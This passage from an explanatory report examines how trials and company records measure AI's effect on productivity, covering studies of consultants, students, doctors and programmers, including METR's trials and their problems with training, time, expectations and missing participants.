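Two experiments led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua trained people to use the AI itself. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Models and people's familiarity with chatbots have changed a great deal since the experiment took place in 2023, but the comparison between the two GPT-4 groups is still useful because it isolates the effect of the training.

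Some of the consultants worked on developing a new shoe, from suggesting ideas to planning how to sell it. According to the 2023 working paper, the quality of their work was 38% higher with GPT-4 alone than without AI, and 42.5% higher with GPT-4 and training in how to use it. GPT-4 alone therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. But the training was about using GPT-4, so the result shows little about guidance on the work itself. Nobody got a guide to product development without the AI, which would have been the equivalent of the hospitals' paper form.

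The other consultants had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing but wrong answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the training. The training seems to have made things worse, perhaps because it encouraged people to trust GPT-4's answers or to rely on it for more of the analysis.

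A study with only the untrained GPT-4 group would have reported a loss of about 14 points, and one that trained everybody would have reported a loss of about 24 with the same model. Training for the AI group is often meant to give the tool a fair chance, as with the interviewee who expected people to need six months' practice. On this task, training made the loss larger, so even training that covers only the tool can affect the result in a direction researchers don't expect.

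The later experiment at Procter & Gamble could not separate the effect of training from the effect of access to AI. Everyone who used AI, alone or with a colleague, got a training session on prompting and a set of prompts to try, while people without AI didn't get this training.

In the 2025 working paper, people working alone with AI produced ideas that scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those of people working alone without it. The AI group also received a training session and prompts, so the 0.37 is the combined effect of all three. If the prompts only showed people how to phrase a request, separating these effects matters little to someone planning to introduce AI with similar training. But if the prompts also led people through the steps of developing a product, some of the gain may have come from that method, which a worksheet could have given to everyone, with or without AI.

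The consultants' results give some reason to think that the training explains only a small part of this gain. Both experiments involved professionals developing consumer products, and the introduction to prompting added little to GPT-4's effect among the consultants. This evidence is indirect, though, because the training differed between the experiments and a company's own product developers may not respond as consultants do.

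### Giving students ChatGPT, training or both

None of these studies of generative AI gave one group a method without the AI. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) did, in a trial with 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. Students received ChatGPT, training in reasoning, both or neither. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

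The training was a short game with twelve questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a clear chain of cause and effect, explain why each step should happen, and say under what conditions their claim would be wrong. They saw worked examples and got feedback on every answer. The other students answered the same questions without the examples, explanations or feedback. This is a better control than giving them no game, because everyone spent time on a game before the main task.

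All the students then read about the university's merchandise shop, which sold mostly to current students and their families. They had to write about 180 words of advice on making former students more aware of the merchandise and getting more of them to buy and use it. Those with access could consult ChatGPT in another browser tab. The experiment took place in November 2025 but used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what current models can do.

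Twenty master's students graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which group each writer belonged to. Three of them read each answer. These are the average scores before any statistical adjustment:

| | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 2.24 (249 students) | 3.07 (197 students) |
| Reasoning training | 2.14 (256 students) | 3.04 (351 students) |

ChatGPT raised the score by 0.83 points among students without the training and by 0.91 among students with it. The difference between these effects, the interaction, is 0.07 points with a standard error of 0.125, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest overlap between ChatGPT and the training to a modest boost from combining them. The training alone lowered the score by 0.10 points.

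If the researchers had compared only students who had both ChatGPT and the training with students who had neither, as many studies of bundled treatments do, they would have found a gain of 0.81 points. Attributing all of it to ChatGPT would have been almost right, because the training had so little effect on the score.

The small differences in the table are less certain than one might expect from the number of students, because the researchers assigned whole classes to groups and had only 13 classes. The group with both treatments had four classes and the other groups had three each, so one class that was unusually strong or had a bad morning could shift a group's average. Asirvatham and colleagues allowed for similarities among students when calculating their margins of error, but they divided the classes into 50 smaller clusters, which may make the results look more precise than they are.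 Differences between classes could explain the small negative effect of the training, but they are unlikely to explain an effect as large as ChatGPT's.

### What the graders rewarded

It would be a mistake to conclude from these scores that the training failed. Students who had it gave more explanations of why their ideas should work, by about 0.55 standard deviations, and were more willing to say when they might fail, by about 0.85. Their ideas also varied more, both within each answer and compared with other students' answers. ChatGPT alone produced almost none of these changes, though it did make the logic of the answers more coherent. (An AI model rated the reasoning, so these measures have their own possible errors.)

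The grading criteria gave no credit for most of this. They measured how well the advice would raise awareness and encourage purchases. Full marks for awareness, for example, required a wide range of ways to reach former students, several concrete ways to make the products memorable, and a scheme for spreading the message further. These criteria favour answers with many conventional marketing ideas, which a chatbot can produce easily. Students with ChatGPT included about two more ideas than students without it.

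The training encouraged students to discuss possible failure, explain mechanisms and offer unusual ideas, but graders gave lower scores to answers that did any of these than to answers that were otherwise similar on the measured features. With only 180 words, a student who explained when a discount might not work had less room to suggest a loyalty scheme. A manager deciding whether to spend money on the discount might have preferred the answer that explained this risk.

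The researchers also compared the students' advice with recommendations from a marketing professor, a manager of the shop and a former student with relevant expertise. They interviewed these experts separately and wrote down their advice on the spot, so that it would not come from a chatbot. ChatGPT made the students' answers more similar to all three experts' advice, so its advantage was not only due to how the graders scored. The training made no clear difference. But similarity to an expert is another measure that favours conventional answers, so it can't show whether the unusual ideas were good.

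To separate the effect of better writing from that of better advice, Asirvatham and colleagues adjusted the scores for the number and variety of ideas, the quality of the reasoning and many features of the text. ChatGPT's estimated effect fell from 0.86 points to 0.36. They attributed the remainder, which they put at about half of the benefit, to the substance of the advice.

That conclusion is less certain than the main result, because ChatGPT changed both the number of ideas and the style of the writing. Adjusting for them risks the same bias as in the experiment about the Colorado judge. Having more ideas may also be part of giving better advice, so the adjustment could remove some of the real improvement in content along with the effect of style. The trial firmly supports the 0.83-point effect of having ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish exactly how much of that effect came from style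 and how much from content.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the company's summary of the trial, describes ChatGPT and the training as complementary. Each improved something the other did not, but there was no clear sign on the graders' score that either made the other more effective. There was such a sign on some measures of reasoning, including the coherence of students' logic. The training alone improved coherence by about 0.15 standard deviations, ChatGPT alone by about 0.45, and the two together by roughly 1.1, well above the sum of their separate effects.

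According to the summary, students also weren't simply handing their assignments to ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is indirect. Trained students kept producing more varied ideas when they had ChatGPT, which suggests they still used what they had learned. But the researchers acknowledge they couldn't tell whether students gained any knowledge from ChatGPT or only obtained its output. The study had no equivalent of the customer-support outages, when people had to work without the tool.

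The students' training limits what the trial can show about guidance. The hospital forms covered the information doctors needed for the diagnosis in front of them, but the students' reasoning game was deliberately unrelated to business and taught skills that the grading criteria did not reward. Its small effect on the score is good evidence that a brief lesson in general reasoning couldn't replace ChatGPT on this task. A one-page list of ways to reach former students and persuade them to buy might have come much closer, but no group had one. The 0.83 points therefore measure how much ChatGPT helped students who had no guidance on marketing beyond the case itself.

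## Do people with AI do better because they spend more time or effort?

Two groups can have the same guidance and still differ in how long they work. A doctor who spends two more minutes on a case may write a better treatment plan with or without a chatbot, so a higher score for doctors with AI could partly come from the extra minutes. In trials that recorded time, AI made people slower in some and faster in others, so researchers can't correct a trial that didn't record time by assuming that the AI group worked longer.

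### Doctors who took longer and scored higher

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 doctors on written cases adapted from real patients. The questions were mostly about management (choosing tests and treatments) rather than diagnosis. In one case, a 72-year-old woman has short episodes of an irregular heartbeat after urgent gallbladder surgery. The doctor must decide whether she needs a blood thinner, which one, and how to monitor her heart after she goes home.

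Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 along with their usual sources, such as Google and medical reference sites, while the rest had only those sources. Each session lasted an hour, and the researchers asked doctors to finish as many of the five cases as they could while putting quality first. The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024, so the size of the gain reflects what an old model could do.

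Doctors with GPT-4 earned 43.0% of the available points on average, and those without it earned 35.7%. The estimated gain was 6.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases. But doctors with GPT-4 also spent longer on each case, about 13.4 minutes compared with 11.5.

The doctors using AI may have written longer answers too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of the same trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that AI models tend to write at length and that these doctors might have scored better for that reason alone. For the published article, the team repeated the comparison, adjusting for time and length. The last two rows of this table come from the article's supplement.

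| What the analysis adjusted for | Gain with GPT-4 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor length | 6.5 | 2.7 to 10.2 |
| Time spent on the case | 5.4 | 1.7 to 9.0 |
| Length of the answer | 3.7 | 0.7 to 6.7 |
| Both | 3.3 | 0.4 to 6.1 |

On these figures, the extra time explains about a sixth of the gain. This fits the team's estimate that each additional minute on a case was associated with 0.6 more points, so two minutes would account for a little over one point. But GPT-4 itself changed how long doctors took, so this adjustment for time may be biased, like the one in the experiment about the Colorado judge. The 5.4 points are a reasonable guess at the gain with time held equal, but the trial didn't measure that gain directly.

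The length of an answer seems to matter more than the time spent on it, partly because of how the answers were scored. Doctors earned points for each suitable test or consideration they named, up to a limit for each question, and lost none for wrong answers. The supplement prints two sample answers to the case about the irregular heartbeat. One earned 21 points out of 23 and the other 8, although both doctors named a suitable blood thinner. The doctor with 8 points decided against starting the drug at that stage and listed far fewer considerations. As with the students' marketing advice, adjusting for length probably removes some useful content too.

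Goh and colleagues suggested that using GPT-4 may have helped partly by giving doctors a "time out" to consider the patient's circumstances. If so, a reminder to stop and think might produce some of the same benefit without AI. They proposed a future trial with a third group of doctors, who would be prompted to pause and consider other factors but would have no AI. Such a trial would apply Clark's replaceability test by measuring how much of the benefit a pause can produce on its own.

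Some evidence suggests that the pause was not the main cause. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 with no doctor involved, it scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. So the doctors could get answers about as good as their own from GPT-4 without thinking for longer. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the researchers ran GPT-4 only five times on each case, using a prompt they had prepared themselves, and the margin of error on the comparison was about eight points either way.

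### Writers who finished sooner

An earlier and simpler experiment found the opposite effect on time. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks like those they might do at work. Access to ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their writing by 18%. Weaker writers benefited most.

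Longer work can't explain this improvement, because the people with ChatGPT worked for less time. The difference in quality might have been larger if they had spent the time they saved revising their drafts, though they may have stopped because they saw nothing left to improve. The study was one of the first of its kind and used the ChatGPT of early 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But it dealt carefully with a small difference in effort that many later studies didn't address.

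People in the ChatGPT group had to open an account, and impatient people might have quit rather than make the effort. If only that group had been asked to sign up, the people left in it would have been more patient on average than those in the control group. Noy and Zhang therefore had the control group sign up for an account with Overleaf, an online editor for technical documents.

The sign-up task matched the effort of opening an account, but it couldn't match people's expectations of the tool. Someone who has just registered for ChatGPT may expect it to write most of their next report, which they wouldn't expect of a document editor.

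### Programmers who took longer but thought they were faster

The best-known evidence that AI can slow people down comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from their projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

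The researchers then decided at random, task by task, whether the programmer could use AI. Every programmer worked under both conditions, so the comparison didn't depend on one group having better programmers. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help.

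Over 246 tasks, allowing AI increased completion time by 19%. The simple difference in average times was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, according to forecasts the programmers made before the random assignment. The researchers used those forecasts to adjust for the difference in difficulty.

The programmers hadn't noticed that AI slowed them down. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they put the reduction at 20%. Expert forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general.

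The researchers labelled what programmers were doing in 84 hours of screen recordings, covering 74 tasks. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent some of that time instead writing prompts, waiting for the AI (about 4% of their total time) and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%). Their screens also showed no activity for a somewhat larger share of the time.

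Waiting for the AI can't fully explain the slowdown. If the AI had answered instantly and nothing else had changed, tasks would still have taken about 14% longer than without it. This estimate is rough, because the labelled recordings include too many short tasks. Unreliable suggestions were probably a bigger problem. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and one reported losing at least an hour on a task before discarding the AI's changes and doing the work by hand.

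### Was the work easier, or was there more of it?

AI may have made the programmers' work easier even though it slowed them down, a question Becker and colleagues left open. Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. If AI made the work less tiring, they might have been willing to accept a slower pace, and some might have been able to work longer in a day, which completion times for single tasks wouldn't show. But another programmer noticed no difference in effort, and people who wrongly believe that a tool makes them faster have a reason to keep using it even if it doesn't make their work easier.

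The programmers earned $150 an hour, so if AI offered an easier but slower way to do a task, they could take it without losing money. With a fixed fee per task, they would have earned less for their time. Hourly pay was the same for both kinds of task, so it couldn't have produced a difference by itself, but it may have allowed one to appear. The researchers expected it to have little effect on behaviour. They had considered paying a bonus for each completed task, but decided against it because programmers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards.

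Programmers may also have taken longer with AI because they did more. The researchers fixed the list of tasks in advance, but a task such as improving a feature can have a small solution or a large one. Programmers wrote 47% more code with AI per hour that they had expected the task to take without it. One said they probably wouldn't have put so much work into the project's Python tools without AI.

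But this evidence is weak. The difference in the amount of code could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and AI can write long code that does no more than a short version would. The researchers asked programmers whether AI had led them to expand their tasks, and those who said yes were slowed down less than those who said no. If larger solutions had caused the delay, one would expect the opposite. That comparison isn't reliable either, because it depends on only 16 people recalling their own behaviour, so larger solutions might account for some of the 19% slowdown.

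The study may also have encouraged people to use AI too much. Several programmers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use it when it didn't help. The slowdown appeared greater among those who said they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a clear difference.

Other explanations for the slowdown have less support. Poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain it, because screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown as the times programmers reported. Having to repair sloppy code later doesn't explain it alone either. After a colleague reviewed their work, programmers spent an average of 15 more minutes on tasks with AI and 9 more on tasks without it, a small difference that was not statistically significant.

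Becker and colleagues thought the most likely causes of the slowdown were the programmers' excessive optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects, and the AI's unreliability and its lack of information about unwritten conventions. The programmers' forecasts support part of this explanation. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (at least a third). The slowdown came from the other tasks, where they used AI even though it could help less.

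The 19% slowdown applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. METR's 2026 follow-up is better evidence about later tools, though by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The gap between what people believed and what happened is a more general warning against relying on surveys, which would have led METR to report a 20% gain.

### What people expect from AI

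An *expectancy effect* is a change in results caused by what people believe about a treatment rather than by the treatment itself. Drug trials can guard against this by giving the control group a dummy pill that looks like the real one, so that nobody knows who is getting the drug, but there is no obvious dummy version of a chatbot.

Being given AI, or being denied it, could make people try more or less hard. Someone with AI may keep working on a hard task because it now seems possible, or may stop concentrating because they trust the chatbot to get it right. In the control group, some people may work harder to prove that they don't need AI, while others may give up because they feel disadvantaged. High expectations of AI can also lower performance. METR's programmers were slower with AI, but they probably kept using it because they believed it was saving them time.

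*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studied expectations by describing the same models differently to 162 people recruited online. Each person read an introductory page and then used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. The page accurately described the model for a third of them, told another third that they would use a better model than the one they got, and told the rest that they would use a worse one. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of initials.

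Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. Whether the model had met people's expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it predicted how their ratings changed, but their performance on the tasks did not.

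The descriptions also changed how people worked, most clearly on the task with the initials. People who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages, usually telling it what to do, while people who expected a weak one sent fewer, longer messages and worked out ideas with it. The phrases the first group submitted were also about twice as similar to the model's wording. This suggests that people put less of their own thought into the result when they expect the AI to be good. But this task always came last, so the effect may have been stronger there because it had built up over the session.

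Morabito and colleagues found that the quality of the work depended on the model people actually used and not on its description. The effect of the model is well supported, but the lack of an effect from the description is less certain. Their estimate implies that, with a model of the same quality, people given the flattering description did about 0.28 standard deviations better than those given the unflattering one. Judging by the p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 in favor of the unflattering description to nearly 0.8 in favor of the flattering one. Another AI model, GPT-5, scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human judges, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

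The experiment also gave everybody some kind of AI, so it can show what happens when people expect a better or worse chatbot, but not how people behave when they learn that others have one and they don't. The clearest lesson for trials that compare AI with no AI is that people's ratings of how much a model helped them partly reflect the reputation it had before they used it.

### When the researchers test themselves

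Expectations are an especially obvious concern when the participants are also the researchers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied computational reproduction, which means running the code behind a published paper to see whether it gives the published result. AI agents, which are models that can run code and carry out many steps by themselves, already had almost perfect scores on CORE-Bench, a test of this task. The study examined whether an agent would also help people with real papers.

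Five of the authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They were randomly assigned which papers to try with an agent and which to try without one. Each person made ten attempts, five with the agent and five without, for 50 sessions in total. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, a model from 2026. In sessions without the agent, people could search the web but couldn't use generative AI, including search engines' AI summaries.

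Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The real ratio may be higher, because sessions had a three-hour limit. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached this limit before producing a result, and none of the sessions with the agent did.

The authors knew what the study was for and acknowledged that this could have influenced them. Someone who expects the agent to win might search a little less urgently when working alone. The team published detailed logs of both kinds of session so that outsiders could look for signs of this.

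Any such bias would probably have mainly affected the sessions without AI. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work once a person had started it, so the person's motivation could hardly have changed how long the work took. Bias could explain the entire result only if the participants took about twice as long as necessary whenever they worked alone. That seems unlikely, but a smaller bias is quite possible and would be hard to detect with only five people.

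The study also shows why time and effort should be measured separately. Session length includes time when the agent was working and the person had little to do. A researcher who starts an agent and then reads a paper for an hour has spent an hour by this measure, but very little effort. The saving in effort may therefore have been much larger than the saving in time. It's uncertain how much of the work was correct, though, because the researchers could check it only against the results in the original papers, not against verified answers.

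The logs also contain some evidence about persistence. People and agents ran into the same kind of obstacle on the same paper 39 times, such as a missing file or software that wouldn't install. The agent recovered more completely in 11 of these cases and the person in 6, with no difference in the other 22. Overall, people left 11 of their 60 obstacles unresolved, while the agent at least partly overcame all but 2 of its 114. These totals aren't directly comparable, because a person at an ordinary computer would never meet some of the agent's obstacles. But they suggest that an agent may raise the success rate partly because it keeps trying fixes after a person would have stopped.

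AI halved the time in this study but lengthened it in METR's, perhaps because the tasks differed. METR's programmers were changing code they knew extremely well and had to check that every change met their project's standards, while Nadgir and colleagues were running unfamiliar code written by strangers. The models were also about a year apart. METR's researchers had said that AI might save a lot of time on unfamiliar code.

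### Fixed time, free time and pay for results

A trial that gives everyone the same amount of time measures what people can achieve in that time, so neither group can do better by working longer. But the result depends on the limit, because a short one favours the faster method. After three hours, everyone with the agent had a result, compared with 20 of the 25 attempts without it. If the limit had been a full day, perhaps all 25 would have succeeded, and a study that recorded only success would have found no benefit from AI.

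The time limit also has to apply to each item the researchers score. The doctors all had an hour, but they could divide it among the cases as they liked, and those with GPT-4 spent longer on each case. They completed 178 cases in total, while the same number of doctors without GPT-4 completed 197. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 20% higher per case before any adjustment, but their total score on completed cases was only about 9% higher. The 20% figure is more relevant to a doctor with one difficult patient, and the 9% figure to a doctor with many patients waiting.

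When people can take as long as they like, comparing those with and without AI shows its total effect, including its effect on when they decide to stop. Researchers then have to report time and quality together. The result is easy to interpret if people work both faster and better with AI, as Noy and Zhang's writers did. If quality rises but the work takes longer, whether AI made people more productive depends on what their time is worth.

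METR largely avoided this difficulty because the projects had strict standards, so the finished work was of roughly the same quality and METR could use time alone as the outcome. But if programmers with AI produced larger solutions, the finished work might not have been equivalent, in which case the times aren't directly comparable.

People who can choose how long to work on a task can also give up on it. The programmers in METR's study deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. METR found no sign that whether AI was allowed had influenced these choices. But if AI had led people to finish hard tasks that they would otherwise have abandoned, the average time for completed tasks would have risen, and AI would have appeared to slow people down.

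Paying for results gives both groups a reason to try, so it is less likely that one did badly only because its members didn't care. The newer trials made little use of this. The doctors got a flat fee of $100 or $200, and METR's programmers and Morabito's volunteers were paid by the hour. The volunteers could also win $10 for the best entry in each task, but with 162 people competing, most had little chance.

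Even a generous reward for each success wouldn't make people with and without AI put in equal effort. Suppose a chatbot produces an acceptable report in a minute, and another half hour of editing would raise the writer's payment by a dollar. Most people would skip the editing. Someone without the chatbot, offered the same rate of pay, might need that half hour to earn anything. Both choices are sensible, and the difference in effort is still an effect of AI. Paying for results also encourages people to produce whatever the researchers count, which is why METR avoided it.

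To estimate how much the model itself contributes, researchers would need to give the groups with and without AI the same guidance and the same fixed time for each task, and pay both groups for results so that they keep trying. An employer would learn more from letting people work under the company's usual hours and pay. For misuse research, a trial with plenty of time and a large reward for success would be closer to a determined attacker's situation than one that pays volunteers a flat fee for an afternoon's work.

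## What can be learned once few people work without AI?

Any trial of AI needs some people to work without it. METR found enough willing programmers for its 2025 trial, but when it repeated the experiment later that year, many refused to give up AI even for half of their tasks. Company records avoid this problem because they show what people produced before and after they started using AI. But nobody assigned the start dates, and employers often changed other things at the same time.

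### METR's second trial

The second trial began in August 2025, and METR (2026) published its results the following February. Programmers again chose their own tasks, and METR again randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. Ten of the original 16 programmers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks, for $50 an hour instead of the $150 paid in the first trial.

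The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown. METR thought AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

METR worried most about the people and tasks missing from the trial. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task after learning that they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of these tasks.

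| Problem | Likely effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| Programmers who rely on AI decline to take part | Too small for programmers in general |
| Lower pay gives them less reason to put up with working by hand | Too small for programmers in general |
| Participants hold back tasks they want AI for | Too small for their work as a whole |
| Participants abandon long tasks when they can't use AI | Too small even for the tasks they submitted |
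| Participants do other work while an AI agent is running | Too small if they count the waiting time, otherwise unclear |
| Finished work differs in quality, tests or documentation | Could go either way |
| Participants choose tasks that suit AI | Time saved may exceed the value gained |

Holding a task back from a trial and abandoning it after submission cause different errors. Suppose that three-quarters of a programmer's tasks take 3 hours with or without AI, and the rest take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The average task then takes 2.75 hours with AI and 7.25 without, a saving of 62%. If the programmer holds back the 20-hour tasks, both averages are 3 hours and AI appears to save nothing. That is correct for the tasks in the trial, but not for the programmer's work as a whole. If the programmer instead submits everything but abandons the 20-hour tasks whenever AI is not allowed, the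 averages are 2.75 and 3 hours, a saving of 8%. This is wrong even for the submitted tasks, because the average without AI leaves out a kind of task that the average with AI includes.

All of this assumes that programmers know which tasks AI speeds up. In the 2025 trial they misjudged the average effect but had some sense of which tasks suited AI, so their choices probably reflect to some extent where AI helps. METR therefore had good reason to call its estimate a likely lower bound. It isn't a strict one, because the intervals are wide and some of the smaller problems could bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

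The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also can't be attributed solely to the progress of AI models over those months. Six of the original programmers are missing from the later figure, and the ten who returned may have had more practice with AI by then.

### Losing a tool and gaining one

Even if no people or tasks were missing from a trial, having habitual users work without AI would measure how much they lose when it is taken away, which may differ from how much they gained by adopting it. One programmer in the follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

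Suppose a programmer needed ten hours for a typical task before using AI and now needs seven with it. Adopting AI has saved three hours. If the programmer is out of practice and now takes twelve hours without AI, a trial would measure a saving of five hours. If the programmer has instead learned better habits from AI and can now do the task by hand in eight hours, the trial would measure a saving of one hour.

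There is some evidence for both possibilities. The customer-support agents kept some of what they had learned when their tool broke down. But Scientific American has reported concerns that junior developers who rely heavily on AI may find it harder to write code on their own. A trial could detect this by comparing habitual users who lose access to AI with similar people who have never used it, though developers in the second group are now hard to find.

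The drop in performance when people lose AI is the right measure for a company thinking of cancelling its subscriptions, at least for the first few weeks. A company that has never used AI needs to know how much it would gain by adopting it, and a trial of people who already depend on AI could overestimate or underestimate that gain.

Surveys can reach people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that it made them 3 times as fast, a far larger speedup than the follow-up trial found. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most, while survey respondents may well exaggerate, as programmers did in the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

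METR also asked how much AI increased the value of people's work, and the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the gap between speed and value is that AI lets people quickly do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher may spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but this adds little value if the project didn't need one. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong earlier participants' estimates had been.

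The median survey respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because the salaries were estimated by an AI model and partly because much of the benefit of an employee's work goes to the employer. The question was also hypothetical. METR suggested actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month in a future survey.

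### A company that ordered twice the output

Researchers can study company records without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that a project has accepted. It paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use.

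Developers who were active in early 2025 submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. But the order to double output arrived together with much of the AI use, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A developer under such an order might work longer hours, or split one change into two pull requests, without any help from AI.

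As in the customer-support study, people started using AI at different times, so He et al. could compare the change in each new user's output with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same. The order reached everyone on the same day, so if it made everyone work harder, that effect would cancel out in the comparison.

In this comparison, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. After the order, output rose by about a further 10% that AI adoption didn't explain, but this increase disappeared when the researchers accounted for how much AI each developer had used.

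The order could still have had a considerable effect. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its direct effect from anything else that changed across the company at that time, because it applied to everybody from the same date. The order also prompted many developers to start using AI. Suppose one of them decides in August to take the target seriously, and starts using an AI coding tool and working late. The analysis would attribute the whole increase in that developer's output to AI. The longer hours belong in AI's total effect if AI made them more appealing, but not if the developer was only trying to meet the target. The records may show that the developer worked longer, but they don't show why.

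The researchers found that longer hours and splitting work into smaller pull requests could explain only a small part of the increase. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, compared with 14.1 before the order, and the extra days could account for at most a fifth of the increase. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, while splitting would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. This is fairly good evidence that developers weren't just inflating their output to meet the target, although AI may write more lines than a task needs, and none of the checks measured how useful the code was.

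### When the comparison group uses AI too

The comparison group in this study included 113 developers who had never used AI, according to the logs of the company's two main AI tools. But 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company itself labelled as AI-written. In a trial, use of AI by people assigned to work without it is called *contamination*. It usually makes the effect of AI look smaller, because the comparison group also gets some of the benefit. When He and colleagues counted these 36 as users and corrected some other developers' start dates, their simplest estimate of the average gain rose from 42% to 51%.

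After the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, only 36 developers in the data still worked without AI. Two stricter methods compare new users only with people who hadn't yet started using AI. They give average gains of just 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These methods attribute more of the rise in output in early 2026 to the period itself rather than to AI use, because the output of the few remaining non-users was rising too.

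AI may have caused that shared rise, because better models could have helped everyone at once, including people using AI tools that the logs didn't cover, and AI could have sped up code review. Everyone may also have been trying harder as the deadline approached. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5, if AI caused none of the shared rise, and 2.09, if it caused all of it. The true effect could be smaller than the lower figure, which depends on the finding that people who had used AI more also produced more. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to do.

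The company's measure also left out spending on AI and the decline in human review. Spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviews became routine. The gain was 44% for code projects started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% for older ones. This difference fits METR's 2025 finding that AI slowed experts working on large, long-established projects.

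Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, took their comparison group from the past. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier whose activity was similar at that point and over the previous 12 weeks. Developers who appeared not to use AI in the week that person started might have been using it privately, but this was less likely a year earlier.

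With this choice, anything else that changed during the year can also look like an effect of AI. People may also adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project. Matching people on recent activity helps, but it can't account for what they are about to do. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on people who adopted coding tools that don't use AI. If people tended to start using any new tool when their work picked up, this analysis should have shown an increase too. They report that these tests support their results, as does the fact that trends did not differ before adoption.

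This table shows developers' output as a multiple of what they would have produced without AI tools. The developers had adopted all three generations of these tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
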